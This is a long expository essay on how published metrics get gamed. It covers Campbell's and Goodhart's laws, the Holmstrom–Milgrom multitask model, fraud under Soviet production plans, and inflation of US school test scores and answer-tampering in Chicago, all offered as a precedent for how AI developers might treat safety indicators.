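# Gaming of published institutional metrics as a precedent for AI safety indicators

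## Campbell's law and the ways a published measure is gamed

In the study of public administration, gaming means improving a published number in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the number is meant to measure. Some schools, police forces, hospitals, factories, car makers and banks have done it, usually after somebody tied money, jobs or reputation to the number. Outsiders cannot see directly how safe an AI model is, so they judge models and their developers by safety indicators (scores, thresholds, reports and grades). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete with one another and produce many of these indicators themselves. Older institutions have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and research on what happened there may help predict what competing AI companies will do if the public and regulators judge safety by a few numbers.

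Here, an indicator is a published number or grade that people use to judge something harder to observe, such as a test score used to judge learning. A target is a level of an indicator that somebody has tied to a reward or punishment.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is mostly about designing experiments to test whether social programmes work. Near the end, the American social psychologist Donald T. Campbell set out what he called "pessimistic laws". He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the likelier it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People now call these two claims Campbell's law. An indicator may become inaccurate while the work it measures goes on as before, or it may stay accurate while the work changes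 to suit it.

Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted it was mostly anecdotal. Where superiors judged police departments by clearance rates (the share of crimes solved), officers left complaints unrecorded, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to break-ins he had perhaps never committed. In Texarkana, contractors paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the answers to items on that test. In Vietnam, the US military rated battalions by enemy body counts, and getting bodies to count became a goal in its own right, which Campbell connected with the massacre at My Lai.

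Campbell's less well-known example compares voting and census figures from Chicago. The city took elaborate precautions against fraud in its voting and very few in its census, yet people there trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. This is one observer's impression of one city, but it suggests that the stakes attached to a number can matter more than the safeguards around it.

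Campbell still supported measurement and wanted better evaluation, but he expected gaming to get worse as evaluation by numbers spread. He asked researchers to study how corruption comes to light and to design institutions with the features that expose it. An outside evaluator had caught the coaching in Texarkana, and the teachers' union monitored a later scheme in Seattle. Campbell also urged evaluators to judge policies and to refuse to judge individuals, partly because administrators whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation.

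The British economist Charles Goodhart reached a related idea through monetary policy. Central banks had begun to guide policy by statistical relationships between the stock of money and the rest of the economy. In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he acknowledged that the shocks of 1973 and 1974, including the oil shock, would have weakened these relationships anyway, but he noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst in the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed, as a joke, a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Later writers usually cite the reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

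Most people quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it famous in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the "audit explosion" in British universities. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording a year earlier.

Goodhart's law is about correlations, while Campbell's is about people who are judged by a number. In Goodhart's case, a central bank sees two quantities move together and tries to control one through the other, but the correlation disappears. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the policy itself may have changed the conditions the correlation depended on. Campbell's law adds that people's work suffers along with the number used to judge them. It also treats corruption as a matter of degree, which Strathern's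 wording of Goodhart's law does not. An indicator under pressure may be somewhat corrupt and still worth having, so the extent of the corruption has to be assessed case by case.

### The forms of gaming

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, describes three forms of gaming that earlier writers had documented in Soviet industry.

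Output distortion means neglecting unmeasured work in favour of measured work. Campbell cites an employment office where staff who were rated by the number of cases they handled held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers instead counted the people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help.

A threshold effect occurs when results cluster just on the passing side of a target. Some of this may be welcome, because institutions that were missing the target try harder. But institutions that comfortably meet it have a reason to let their performance slip, and institutions get no credit for effort on cases that are sure to miss the target or sure to meet it.

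The ratchet effect arises when the people who set targets base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to still be in the job then holds performance back, because a very good year brings a very hard target. This differs from other forms of gaming because the manager keeps the indicator down now to make later targets easier to meet.

Bevan and Hood point out that the remedy for each of these last two problems worsens the other. A single target for every unit avoids the ratchet but encourages crowding around the target, while separate targets based on each unit's own past performance reduce the crowding but bring back the ratchet.

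Misreporting, the crudest form of gaming, means changing the record of an event, or the category it is recorded under, without changing the event itself. It ranges from outright fabrication to interpreting an ambiguous definition generously, which is much harder to call dishonest.

Suppose now that an institution has met its target. Bevan and Hood list four things that may have happened:

1. All is well, and the institution is doing what its overseers want in every respect.
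2. The measured work is as good as it looks, but unmeasured work has suffered for it.
3. The institution has hit the target and missed its point.
4. It has not met the target at all, and somebody has manipulated the data to hide this.

When an employment office reports that it met its target of a hundred placements a month, the published figure doesn't show how it reached that number. The office may have found lasting work for a hundred people, perhaps by giving up its training courses. It may instead have put a hundred people into jobs that ended within the week, or found work for eighty and entered twenty of them twice.

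An outsider could narrow this down by knowing what kind of people run the office. Bevan and Hood distinguish providers who report their own failures unasked, those who try honestly but do not advertise their failures, those who share the overseers' aims but still game when they have reason and opportunity, and a few who reject those aims and falsify data to conceal their conduct. Overseers seldom know the mix, and it changes, because an honest office that ranks below a gaming one learns that honesty put it at a disadvantage. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. If they are right, rivalry between institutions should make gaming spread, even where most of them began with no wish to do it.

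### Rewarding one task of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model of how much harm output distortion does. A principal, such as an employer, wants work from an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The principal cannot see the effort, only a score that is usually noisy, and pays the agent a fixed wage plus a rate *a* for each point scored. In older models with a single task, a higher rate produced more work but made the agent's income riskier. With two tasks and a score for only one of them, the rate also affects how the agent divides effort between them.

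Call the measured effort m and the unmeasured effort u. Let B be the value of the work to the principal and C its cost to the agent, both depending on m and u. If the score contains no noise, and the agent still does some of each task, the best rate is

a = Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)

Here Bₘ is the value of a little more measured work and Bᵤ the value of a little more unmeasured work. Cₘᵤ and Cᵤᵤ are the rates at which the marginal cost of unmeasured work rises as the agent does more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The ratio Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The principal should therefore base the reward on the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. When the tasks compete for the same hours, the reward should be weaker than the measured task alone would justify, and can even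 be negative. When doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the reward should be stronger. If the agent dislikes risk, noise in the score moves the best reward rate closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for the measured part of a job can be worse than a fixed wage. In their example, a contractor is remodelling a house, and the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose that an hour of work is equally burdensome to the contractor on any task, and that the job is worthless if no hours go to detail. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time, since an hour spent on detail earns nothing extra, and the job ends up worthless. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk. The result assumes that people will willingly do a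 certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the owner asks. If they won't, the fixed wage is much less attractive.

In "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom tried to explain why real contracts contain so few bonus clauses. They argued that rewarding measurable tasks draws effort away from unmeasurable ones, and noted that opponents of paying teachers by test scores had made much the same argument. They suggested giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another, and attaching strong rewards only to the first job.

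The way the two kinds of work combine matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent has ten hours to split between m and u, and the score equals m. In one version, the value of the work is the square root of m times u, so neither kind has value without the other. In the other, the value is m plus u, so an hour of either kind adds the same amount.

| Hours on m | Hours on u | Score | Value if √(m × u) | Value if m + u |
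|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Moving from 5 units of measured work and 5 of unmeasured work to 10 and 0 doubles the score. If each kind of work is useful only with the other, value falls from 5 to 0. If their values add, total value stays the same, and the doubled score still wrongly suggests an improvement.

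The fourth column shows that when an agent who has been neglecting the measured work moves from 2 hours on m and 8 on u towards 5 and 5, the value rises along with the score. Past the even split, the first hour moved to m raises the score by a fifth and lowers the value by about 2 per cent, but the last hour moved reduces the value to zero. A mild target may thus do good where a harsh one on the same indicator does great harm. The example also holds total hours fixed, and a reward may well get people to work longer. Seven hours on m and five on u would produce a higher score and a higher value than the even split.

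Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a similarly mixed answer by a different method. They treat the score as the true goal plus an error, and examine how the average value of the goal changes as scores become extremely high. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the score. For example, if the error is unrelated to the goal and has half its variance, the goal rises by about two thirds of a point for each point of score. They call this benign, although the score is of little use for distinguishing among the very top scorers. In a second setup, errors are occasionally enormous and the largest tend to occur with the poorest results, so choosing the highest scores drives the goal towards its minimum. Both results concern extreme scores under assumed distributions, and neither models anyone deliberately exploiting the error. They do show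 that pressure on an imperfect measure does not always do harm.

### The second measure

A score of 10 in the table is consistent with every value column, so identifying the true one takes evidence other than the score. The most useful evidence is a second, independent measure of the same thing, with no reward attached to it. Both measures should rise if the work has improved. If somebody has only altered the records or coached for the test, only the rewarded measure rises, and the gap between the two gives a rough estimate of the gaming. Campbell observed that police who failed to write down complaints were hard to catch because no independent record of the complaints existed. For hospital waiting times, Bevan and Hood could at least compare the official figures with surveys of patients.

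Whether people have a reason to game a measure matters as much as whether the measure is independent. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later inquiry recommended a statistical method for monitoring deaths in doctors' practices which, applied to the old data, would have flagged him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known about the method and its thresholds while he was practising, because he would probably have kept his count below the line. The old data were informative because Shipman did not expect anyone to use them to monitor deaths.

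A second measure also has to come from someone with nothing to gain from the first, because an overseer whose reputation rises with the official figures has little reason to commission a check on them.

Two measures of the same thing may disagree for innocent reasons, such as different definitions or a small sample, so a single discrepancy is weak evidence of gaming unless it appears after a target is introduced. A second measure detects output distortion only if it covers the neglected work. It may miss the ratchet effect altogether, because a manager who holds performance back will look mediocre on both measures. Some gaming is visible in the full distribution of results without a second measure, for example when an unlikely number fall just past the target. Bevan and Hood would add audits of the underlying data, unannounced visits and some deliberate uncertainty about what the inspectors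 will check.

Campbell assumed that using several indicators, all acknowledged to be imperfect, would ease the problem, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956. The benefit probably depends largely on whether the extra indicators are also tied to rewards. If they are, people have the same reasons to game them.

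## Soviet production plans

For about sixty years the Soviet Union ran its economy by production targets, and managers' pay and careers depended on meeting them. Party investigators and courts kept files on some of the managers who cheated, and historians can now read some of those files.

### How a plan worked

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set the broad priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. According to Markevich and Gregory, much of the detailed planning took place out of public sight, in departments of Gosplan (the state planning agency), in the ministries and in the enterprises. A factory therefore had some say in the target its superiors would judge it by.

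Harrison (2010) explains in *Forging Success* that planners usually set quotas for industry, construction and transport as a gross value in rubles at fixed prices, and quotas for food and timber as a weight or volume. Planners also counted tons of steel sheet and ton-kilometres of freight. A factory might have several of these indicators at once, with no common unit for trading one off against another. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, observed that directors had to rely on official campaigns to learn which indicator mattered most at a given moment.

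Soviet managers generally put fulfilling the output plan first. The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet emigrants for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). By his figures, which Harrison cites, missing the monthly plan by one percentage point cost a director a bonus of 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and up to 200 per cent in individual cases. A director with a salary of 1,000 rubles and a 40 per cent bonus would earn 1,400 rubles at 100 per cent of the plan and 1,000 at 99 per cent. Repeated failure could also lead to reprimands, reassignment and lasting damage to a career.

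### Tons, rubles and the giant nail

Berliner's informants said that managers rarely risked inventing a figure outright. More often they "prolonged" the month, counting production from the first days of the next month towards the current month's plan. They also kept secret reserves of materials, equipment and labour for bad months.

The unit planners used to measure output affected what factories made. Bevan and Hood base their account of output distortion in Soviet industry on Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), and cite a 1988 work by Berliner for the widespread claim that neglect of quality was endemic from Stalin to Gorbachev. In a later economic history, Nove wrote that factories made steel sheet too heavy because their plan was in tons, and that lorries made useless journeys to run up ton-kilometres. He called such examples "semi-anecdotal", but some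 are well attested. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained publicly that factories made heavy chandeliers to fulfil plans in tons, and over-large sofas because they were the easiest way to fulfil plans in rubles. A factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models of chemical equipment because they weighed less.

The most famous example, the nail factory, may be only a joke. In 1954 the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a single enormous nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that the main thing is that they fulfilled the nail plan in one go. Three years later *Newsweek* reported as fact that a nail factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, had made only small nails while its quota was set by number, and only large ones once it was set by weight. *Newsweek* may have been repeating the joke, or the cartoonist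 may have been exaggerating a real case, but the evidence for output distortion doesn't depend on this example.

Harrison found a better-documented case in the party's files, concerning housing in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals. In the last days of 1960, city leaders illegally accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished. The blocks lacked floors, plastering, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roof. Much the same had happened in earlier years, and repairs to the housing added in 1958 cost 16 million rubles. For 1959 the city executive had cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for achieving it.

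### Holding output back

The ratchet effect gave managers a reason to produce less than they could. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 30 for meeting the plan and 1 more for each unit above it. The first year's plan is 100, and each later plan equals the previous year's output. The factory can make 120 units in the first year but only 110 in the second because of a shortage of materials.

| First-year output | First-year bonus | Second-year plan | Second-year output | Second-year bonus | Total bonus |
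|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 50 |
| 110 | 40 | 110 | 110 | 30 | 70 |
| 105 | 35 | 105 | 110 | 35 | 70 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 110 | 40 | 70 |

A manager who produces 120 units in the first year earns 50 that year and nothing the next. A manager who produces 105 units and then 110 earns 35 each year, which is 20 more in total for making 15 fewer units over the two years.

Because of the ratchet, each extra unit adds 1 to this year's bonus and takes 1 from next year's, so any first-year output from 100 to 110 earns the same total. If the factory could make 120 units in both years, the manager would earn 80 whether first-year output was 105 or 120, and would have no reason to prefer the lower figure. A very good year is risky because a worse one may follow, and the manager would then lose the whole 30. A manager who can't predict next year's supplies therefore has good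 reason to stay close to the plan.

The general version of this problem comes from Weitzman (1980), *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. In its model, an enterprise weighs higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later, over many periods and under uncertainty. The model assumes a rule for raising targets and derives the enterprise's best response. It does not cover whether a shrewder planner would use a different rule, so Laffont and Tirole (1988) class it with work on "nonoptimal mechanisms".

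Another limit is people's freedom to leave. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which participants held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost not at all when there was. Soviet managers could move between ministries, but every ministry answered to the same party, so they probably had less of this protection. The experiments studied competition for workers, so they don't show that rivalry between factories for a good rating would have the same effect.

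Evidence from Soviet industry fits the model fairly well. Nove, as Bevan and Hood quote him, wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Harrison found similar restraint even in 16 cases where managers had lied about their results and the files record the percentage they claimed. The lowest claim was 100 per cent and the median was 100.9, although the managers could have written down almost any number and beating the plan brought generous rewards. They apparently kept their claims low because they were thinking of next year's target.

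### Meat from Ryazan and cotton from Uzbekistan

In December 1958 Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising annual deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, party chief of Ryazan, a rural province near Moscow, promised to triple the province's meat output within a year. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, published the pledge on 9 January 1959. Khrushchev had rushed it into print over the objections of the Central Committee's agricultural department, according to the article *Ryazan miracle*. Other regions then made ambitious promises too.

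Reported deliveries rose sharply at first. Harrison, drawing on the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, describes how the provinces achieved this. Farms slaughtered animals on a massive scale, including horses, which depleted the herds needed for later deliveries. Officials counted the same meat repeatedly as it passed from province to province, and recorded future deliveries as already made. One province could perhaps have covered a shortfall by buying from its neighbours, but not once the neighbours had made the same promises.

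By October 1960 Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million. Many could not pay their peasants, who stopped going to work. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

Harrison argues that the lying may have done some good, because consumers were better off with a plan fulfilled partly by "lies rather than meat". The target was unreachable, and a more honest attempt to reach it would have killed still more animals and caused a worse shortage afterwards.

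Some schemes involved no goods at all. In November 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine could not supply their planned potatoes, so the state procurement office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons that they were supposedly storing until spring. It paid them 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. In spring, with no potatoes to deliver, the farms "bought back" the crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had fulfilled their delivery plan and the office had bought and sold potatoes at the planned margin. In fact, the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went without the food.

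In the Uzbek cotton affair of the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials across Uzbekistan reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. Harrison's records stop in 1962, but they include a much smaller Uzbek case from 1958, in which a cotton farm planted land it had not declared. The farm grew the cotton it reported, but leaving out part of the land inflated its reported yield per hectare.

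### Why supervisors joined in

Harrison worked from two sets of records. The first summarizes 59 of the 160 trials that courts held in a crackdown between October 1946 and June 1947. The second covers 101 investigations by the party's control commission, its internal disciplinary body, from 1943 to 1962. Investigators judged the complaint well founded in 88 of these cases. Where the files record the size of the fraud, it concealed an average shortfall of 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases.

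These averages are weak evidence about the typical manager, since the files include only detected frauds and officials probably picked out the serious ones. Former Soviet officials and employees told earlier researchers that padding was widespread but usually small. Harrison agrees, and suspects that there were at least a hundred times as many minor frauds as there were frauds in the records. This estimate is rough, and its ratio of minor to major cheating comes from surveys of scientists.

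Enterprises that cheated on a large scale usually needed help, because a buyer who received nothing would notice. It also helped if their superiors did not want to find out. Local party and government officials won promotion by reporting that the enterprises below them had met their plans, so exposing a false report would have hurt their own results.

On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, which it did not complete until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44 per cent short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported to Moscow that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, which it did not complete until 15 October. Meanwhile the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition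 between factories. The workers knew the factory had not earned the prize, and their grumbling probably helped expose the deception.

Superiors in the party, local government and ministries made up about 20% of the people accused in the party investigations, but only about 6% of the defendants at the trials. The comparison is rough because the two sets of records cover different years and kinds of case, but it fits Harrison's view that officials who knew about the managers' offences were seldom tried with them.

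Moscow was often lenient too. During the 1946–47 crackdown courts convicted nearly everyone they tried and sentenced four people to death, but in ordinary times the party settled four out of five proven cases with a reassignment or something milder. Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors often could not tell whether a manager had broken the rules for private gain or to keep production going. Sometimes the plan was impossible, and a false report spared the leadership from admitting it. Stalin had assigned a few agencies, which handled planning, statistics, party discipline and policing, to tell him the truth, but even the control commission took an offender's political value into account. Whistle-blowers could expect retaliation from the colleagues and bosses they had exposed.

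The party cases came in three waves, the last and largest peaking in 1960. Harrison thinks these were real increases in fraud rather than the result of crackdowns. In a crackdown, investigators start to pursue smaller offences, so the average loss per case should fall, but in these years it rose along with the number of cases. He attributes the increases to managers copying one another, which would fit Bevan and Hood's suggestion that gaming drives out honesty.

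### Real growth behind the figures

None of this means that Soviet industrial growth was invented. Steel output rose from 4.3 million tons in 1928 to 45.2 million in 1955, according to the Soviet figures in Time's *Communists Great Expectations*. Even if every steelworks in 1955 had padded its output by a quarter of the reported total, the average for the frauds in Harrison's trials, and none had done so in 1928, output would still have grown nearly eightfold. The official series in Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000) also shows coal output rising from 149 million tons in 1945 to 236 million in 1949, though much of that was recovery from the war. Tonnage does not measure the quality of the steel or whether anyone needed it.

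Nove argued that cheating should not distort growth rates much if managers cheat about equally every year. If everyone adds 5 per cent each year, reported output is 5 per cent too high but its growth rate is correct. Harrison's waves of cheating weaken this argument for particular years, especially around 1960, but he still thinks fraud is an unlikely source of error in long-run growth. Some schemes only moved output from one month to another, and when investigators found a large fraud, they were supposed to remove it from the plan results. Published meat production for 1960 and 1961 was slightly below the 1959 figure.

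Planners also knew that enterprises understated what they could do. In a reform proposal, the economist Evsei Liberman wrote that enterprises' calculations were "as a rule, far lower than their true potentials" (*Liberman Proposal*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). A planner can respond by adding a margin to every factory's offer, but this penalises factories that made honest offers. Liberman instead proposed giving enterprises a stake in using their full capacity. In 1965 the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, announced a partly similar reform in *On Improving Industrial Management*. Superiors were to judge enterprises less by gross output and more by profit, sales and quality.

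Totals could still mislead in 1977, when the value of industrial output grew by 5.7 per cent against a plan of 5.6 and all but two industrial ministries fulfilled their plans. Yet a CIA study found that output had fallen short of plan for more than two thirds of the individual commodities with published figures. Ministries may have favoured expensive goods, or planners may have lowered some ministries' targets during the year, and the totals alone don't show which.

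## School test scores in the United States

During the 1980s, many states and school districts began holding schools accountable for test scores they had previously used to monitor pupils' progress. Many pupils also took another test that did not count for their school, and researchers soon started comparing the two sets of results. This makes American school scores easier to check than Soviet factory output, for which historians seldom have an independent count.

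### What depended on the scores

By the late 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and TAAS scores affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. California offered bonuses of up to $25,000 to teachers in schools with large score gains. From 1996, Chicago's school district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It could close schools that did not improve and dismiss or reassign their staff. Chicago also began to make pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades (from about age 8 to 14) repeat the year if they scored below a minimum.

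Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act in 2001. It required every state to set absolute targets for its schools and hold them accountable for meeting them (Gamoran, 2013, *Educational Inequality in the Wake of No Child Left Behind*). States had to test reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. They judged a school by the share of its pupils who scored as "proficient", both overall and within groups such as poor or disabled pupils, and that share had to reach 100 per cent by 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing the target had to offer transfers, then free tutoring, and could eventually lose their staff. But each state chose its own test and pass mark. Congress replaced the law in 2015 and kept the annual tests.

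### Coaching for a known test

Teaching to the test can mean teaching the subject the test covers, as the designers of these systems hoped, or drilling pupils in the kinds of question that one particular test uses. Both raise scores, but drilling produces score inflation, in which scores rise more than pupils' knowledge does.

Many people already suspected that test scores were inflated by the late 1980s, when John Cannell, a doctor, pointed out that nearly every state reported its pupils to be above the national average. This was partly because pupils were being compared with old, easy norms. To find out how much was due to coaching, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced its official commercial multiple-choice test with a similar one in 1987. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840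 third-graders in 36 schools, where teachers no longer had a reason to prepare pupils for it.

The scores below are in grade equivalents. Each tenth is one month of schooling, and 3.7 was the national median for third-graders at that time of year.

| Year | Test | Median school's score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first official year | 3.7 |
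| 1990 | New test, fourth official year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |
| 1990 | The same results on newer norms | 3.7 |

In 1990, the median school scored six months above the national median on the official test, but only matched the national median, at 3.7, on the old test it had stopped preparing for. Pupils had also scored 3.7 when they first took the official test in 1987, so three years of rising official scores may have reflected hardly any improvement in mathematics. The match is only approximate because the two tests use different scales. Some schools had much larger gaps between the two tests, and one scored more than three years lower on the old test.

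Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had scored lower because they did not try on a test that had no consequences. They gave another group a parallel form of the official test, with different questions in the same style. Those pupils scored within a month of their official results, so lack of effort can't explain much of the gap. This also suggests that teachers were coaching for the test's style and content rather than leaking its exact questions. A further group took a test the researchers had written to cover the same mathematics, partly with open-ended questions. After an adjustment for the test's difficulty, these pupils scored seven months lower than on the official test.

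In reading, the gap was smaller and less consistent. The median school scored nearly the same on the old and new tests in 1990, but official reading scores had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain to check.

The article *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the study by Koretz and colleagues rests on an unnamed district and unnamed tests. The complaint is fair because nobody else can repeat the work. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts considered the study politically dangerous, and one withdrew a few weeks before testing.

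Scores on the Texas state test, TAAS, rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country. The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the state's governor, George W. Bush, was a candidate. It expressed gains in standard deviations so that they could be compared between tests. For a sense of scale, third-graders in small classes in Tennessee read about 0.25 standard deviations better than those in large ones.

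Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others. Much of the NAEP gain was part of a national improvement. White pupils in Texas gained 0.08 more than white pupils nationally, and other pupils in Texas gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43, clearly faster than in the rest of the country. TAAS gains were still several times as large as NAEP gains in every comparison.

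The gap between black and white pupils shrank sharply on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the NAEP gap. Coaching may have been heaviest in low-scoring schools, where more pupils were black or Hispanic. A less troubling explanation is that TAAS was too easy for the best pupils, who had no room to improve while others caught up.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between school averages was only 0.02, so a parent comparing these schools by their average TAAS score would have learned almost nothing about how they ranked on the other test. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions because there were so few schools and none had been chosen to represent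 the state.

Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent contradiction. The two findings can both be right because the teams asked different questions. The earlier team compared states after allowing for differences in their pupils' backgrounds, and found that Texas did well. Klein and colleagues asked whether the rise on TAAS also appeared on NAEP, and found that most of it did not.

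### Why NAEP was hard to game

In the 1990s, teachers, schools and pupils had little to gain from a good NAEP result. The programme tested only a sample of schools, chosen by outsiders, and published no scores for individual pupils, schools or districts. It did not cover every subject or run every year.

Preparing for NAEP would also have been difficult. Each pupil answered only a fraction of the questions, so the full test could cover far more material than one child could finish in one sitting. It mixed multiple-choice questions with short answers and essays. Trained administrators gave the test, whereas Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils. Texas also released the TAAS questions after each test and wrote very similar ones for the next year, which made practice worthwhile.

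NAEP had weaknesses as a second measure. Pupils may not have tried hard, though Klein and colleagues argue that this should not distort a trend as long as effort stays about the same from year to year. In the state samples, some administrators worked for the local district. Texas schools were also excluding more disabled pupils from testing while schools elsewhere were excluding fewer, so even the modest NAEP gains may be somewhat too high. A state might also teach things NAEP doesn't cover, so some of the gain that appeared only on TAAS may have been real, but probably not most of it, since reading and arithmetic are much the same in Texas as in other states.

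NAEP could show that a state's scores were inflated, but the features that protected it also kept it from showing which schools had inflated them. Klein and colleagues therefore proposed occasional audits in which pupils would take an outside test alongside the official one.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Under No Child Left Behind, a school's result depended on how many pupils passed, not on how far each pupil had progressed. If the pass mark is 60, a pupil who improves from 58 to 61 adds one to the school's total, while a pupil who improves from 20 to 50 adds nothing. Schools therefore had reason to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark.

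Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the Illinois state test in 2002, when a new federal law raised its stakes, with fifth-graders who took it in 2001. They matched pupils by their third-grade scores, and made a similar comparison for the district's own 1996 reforms. After both changes, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. Scores of the weakest pupils did not rise, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The pass mark differed between grades and years, and the pupils who gained most tended to be those near whichever mark applied.

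Extra teaching may have helped pupils in the middle, so the harm was to the pupils who went without it. But these gains were measured on the tests tied to rewards, and coaching may also have inflated them, so the comparison is better evidence of where schools directed their effort than of how much pupils learned.

Schools also responded in ways that had little to do with teaching. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) cites research that found that schools moved pupils into special education, where their scores might not count, and neglected subjects outside the tests. Some schools served meals with more calories on test days, and some were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period. Neglecting untested subjects is the kind of output distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

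### Altered answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt tried to measure how often teachers or administrators cheated outright. They had the answers that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven gave to every test question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. They did not have the answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures and relied on two other signs of cheating.

One was a jump in scores that did not last. If a teacher fills in correct answers, the class's scores rise sharply that year, but the pupils have learned nothing extra and tend to fall back the next year. For each class, Jacob and Levitt calculated

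jump = (this year's gain rank)² + (1 − next year's gain rank)²

where each rank runs from 0, for the smallest gain in the city, to 1, for the largest. A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then an ordinary 0.50, which gives 1.15.

The other sign of cheating was an odd pattern of answers, because a teacher in a hurry may change the same run of questions for many pupils. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' past and future scores and background to estimate how likely each pupil was to choose each answer. They then searched every class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, whether the matches were concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.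 They combined the four measures into a single rank for each class.

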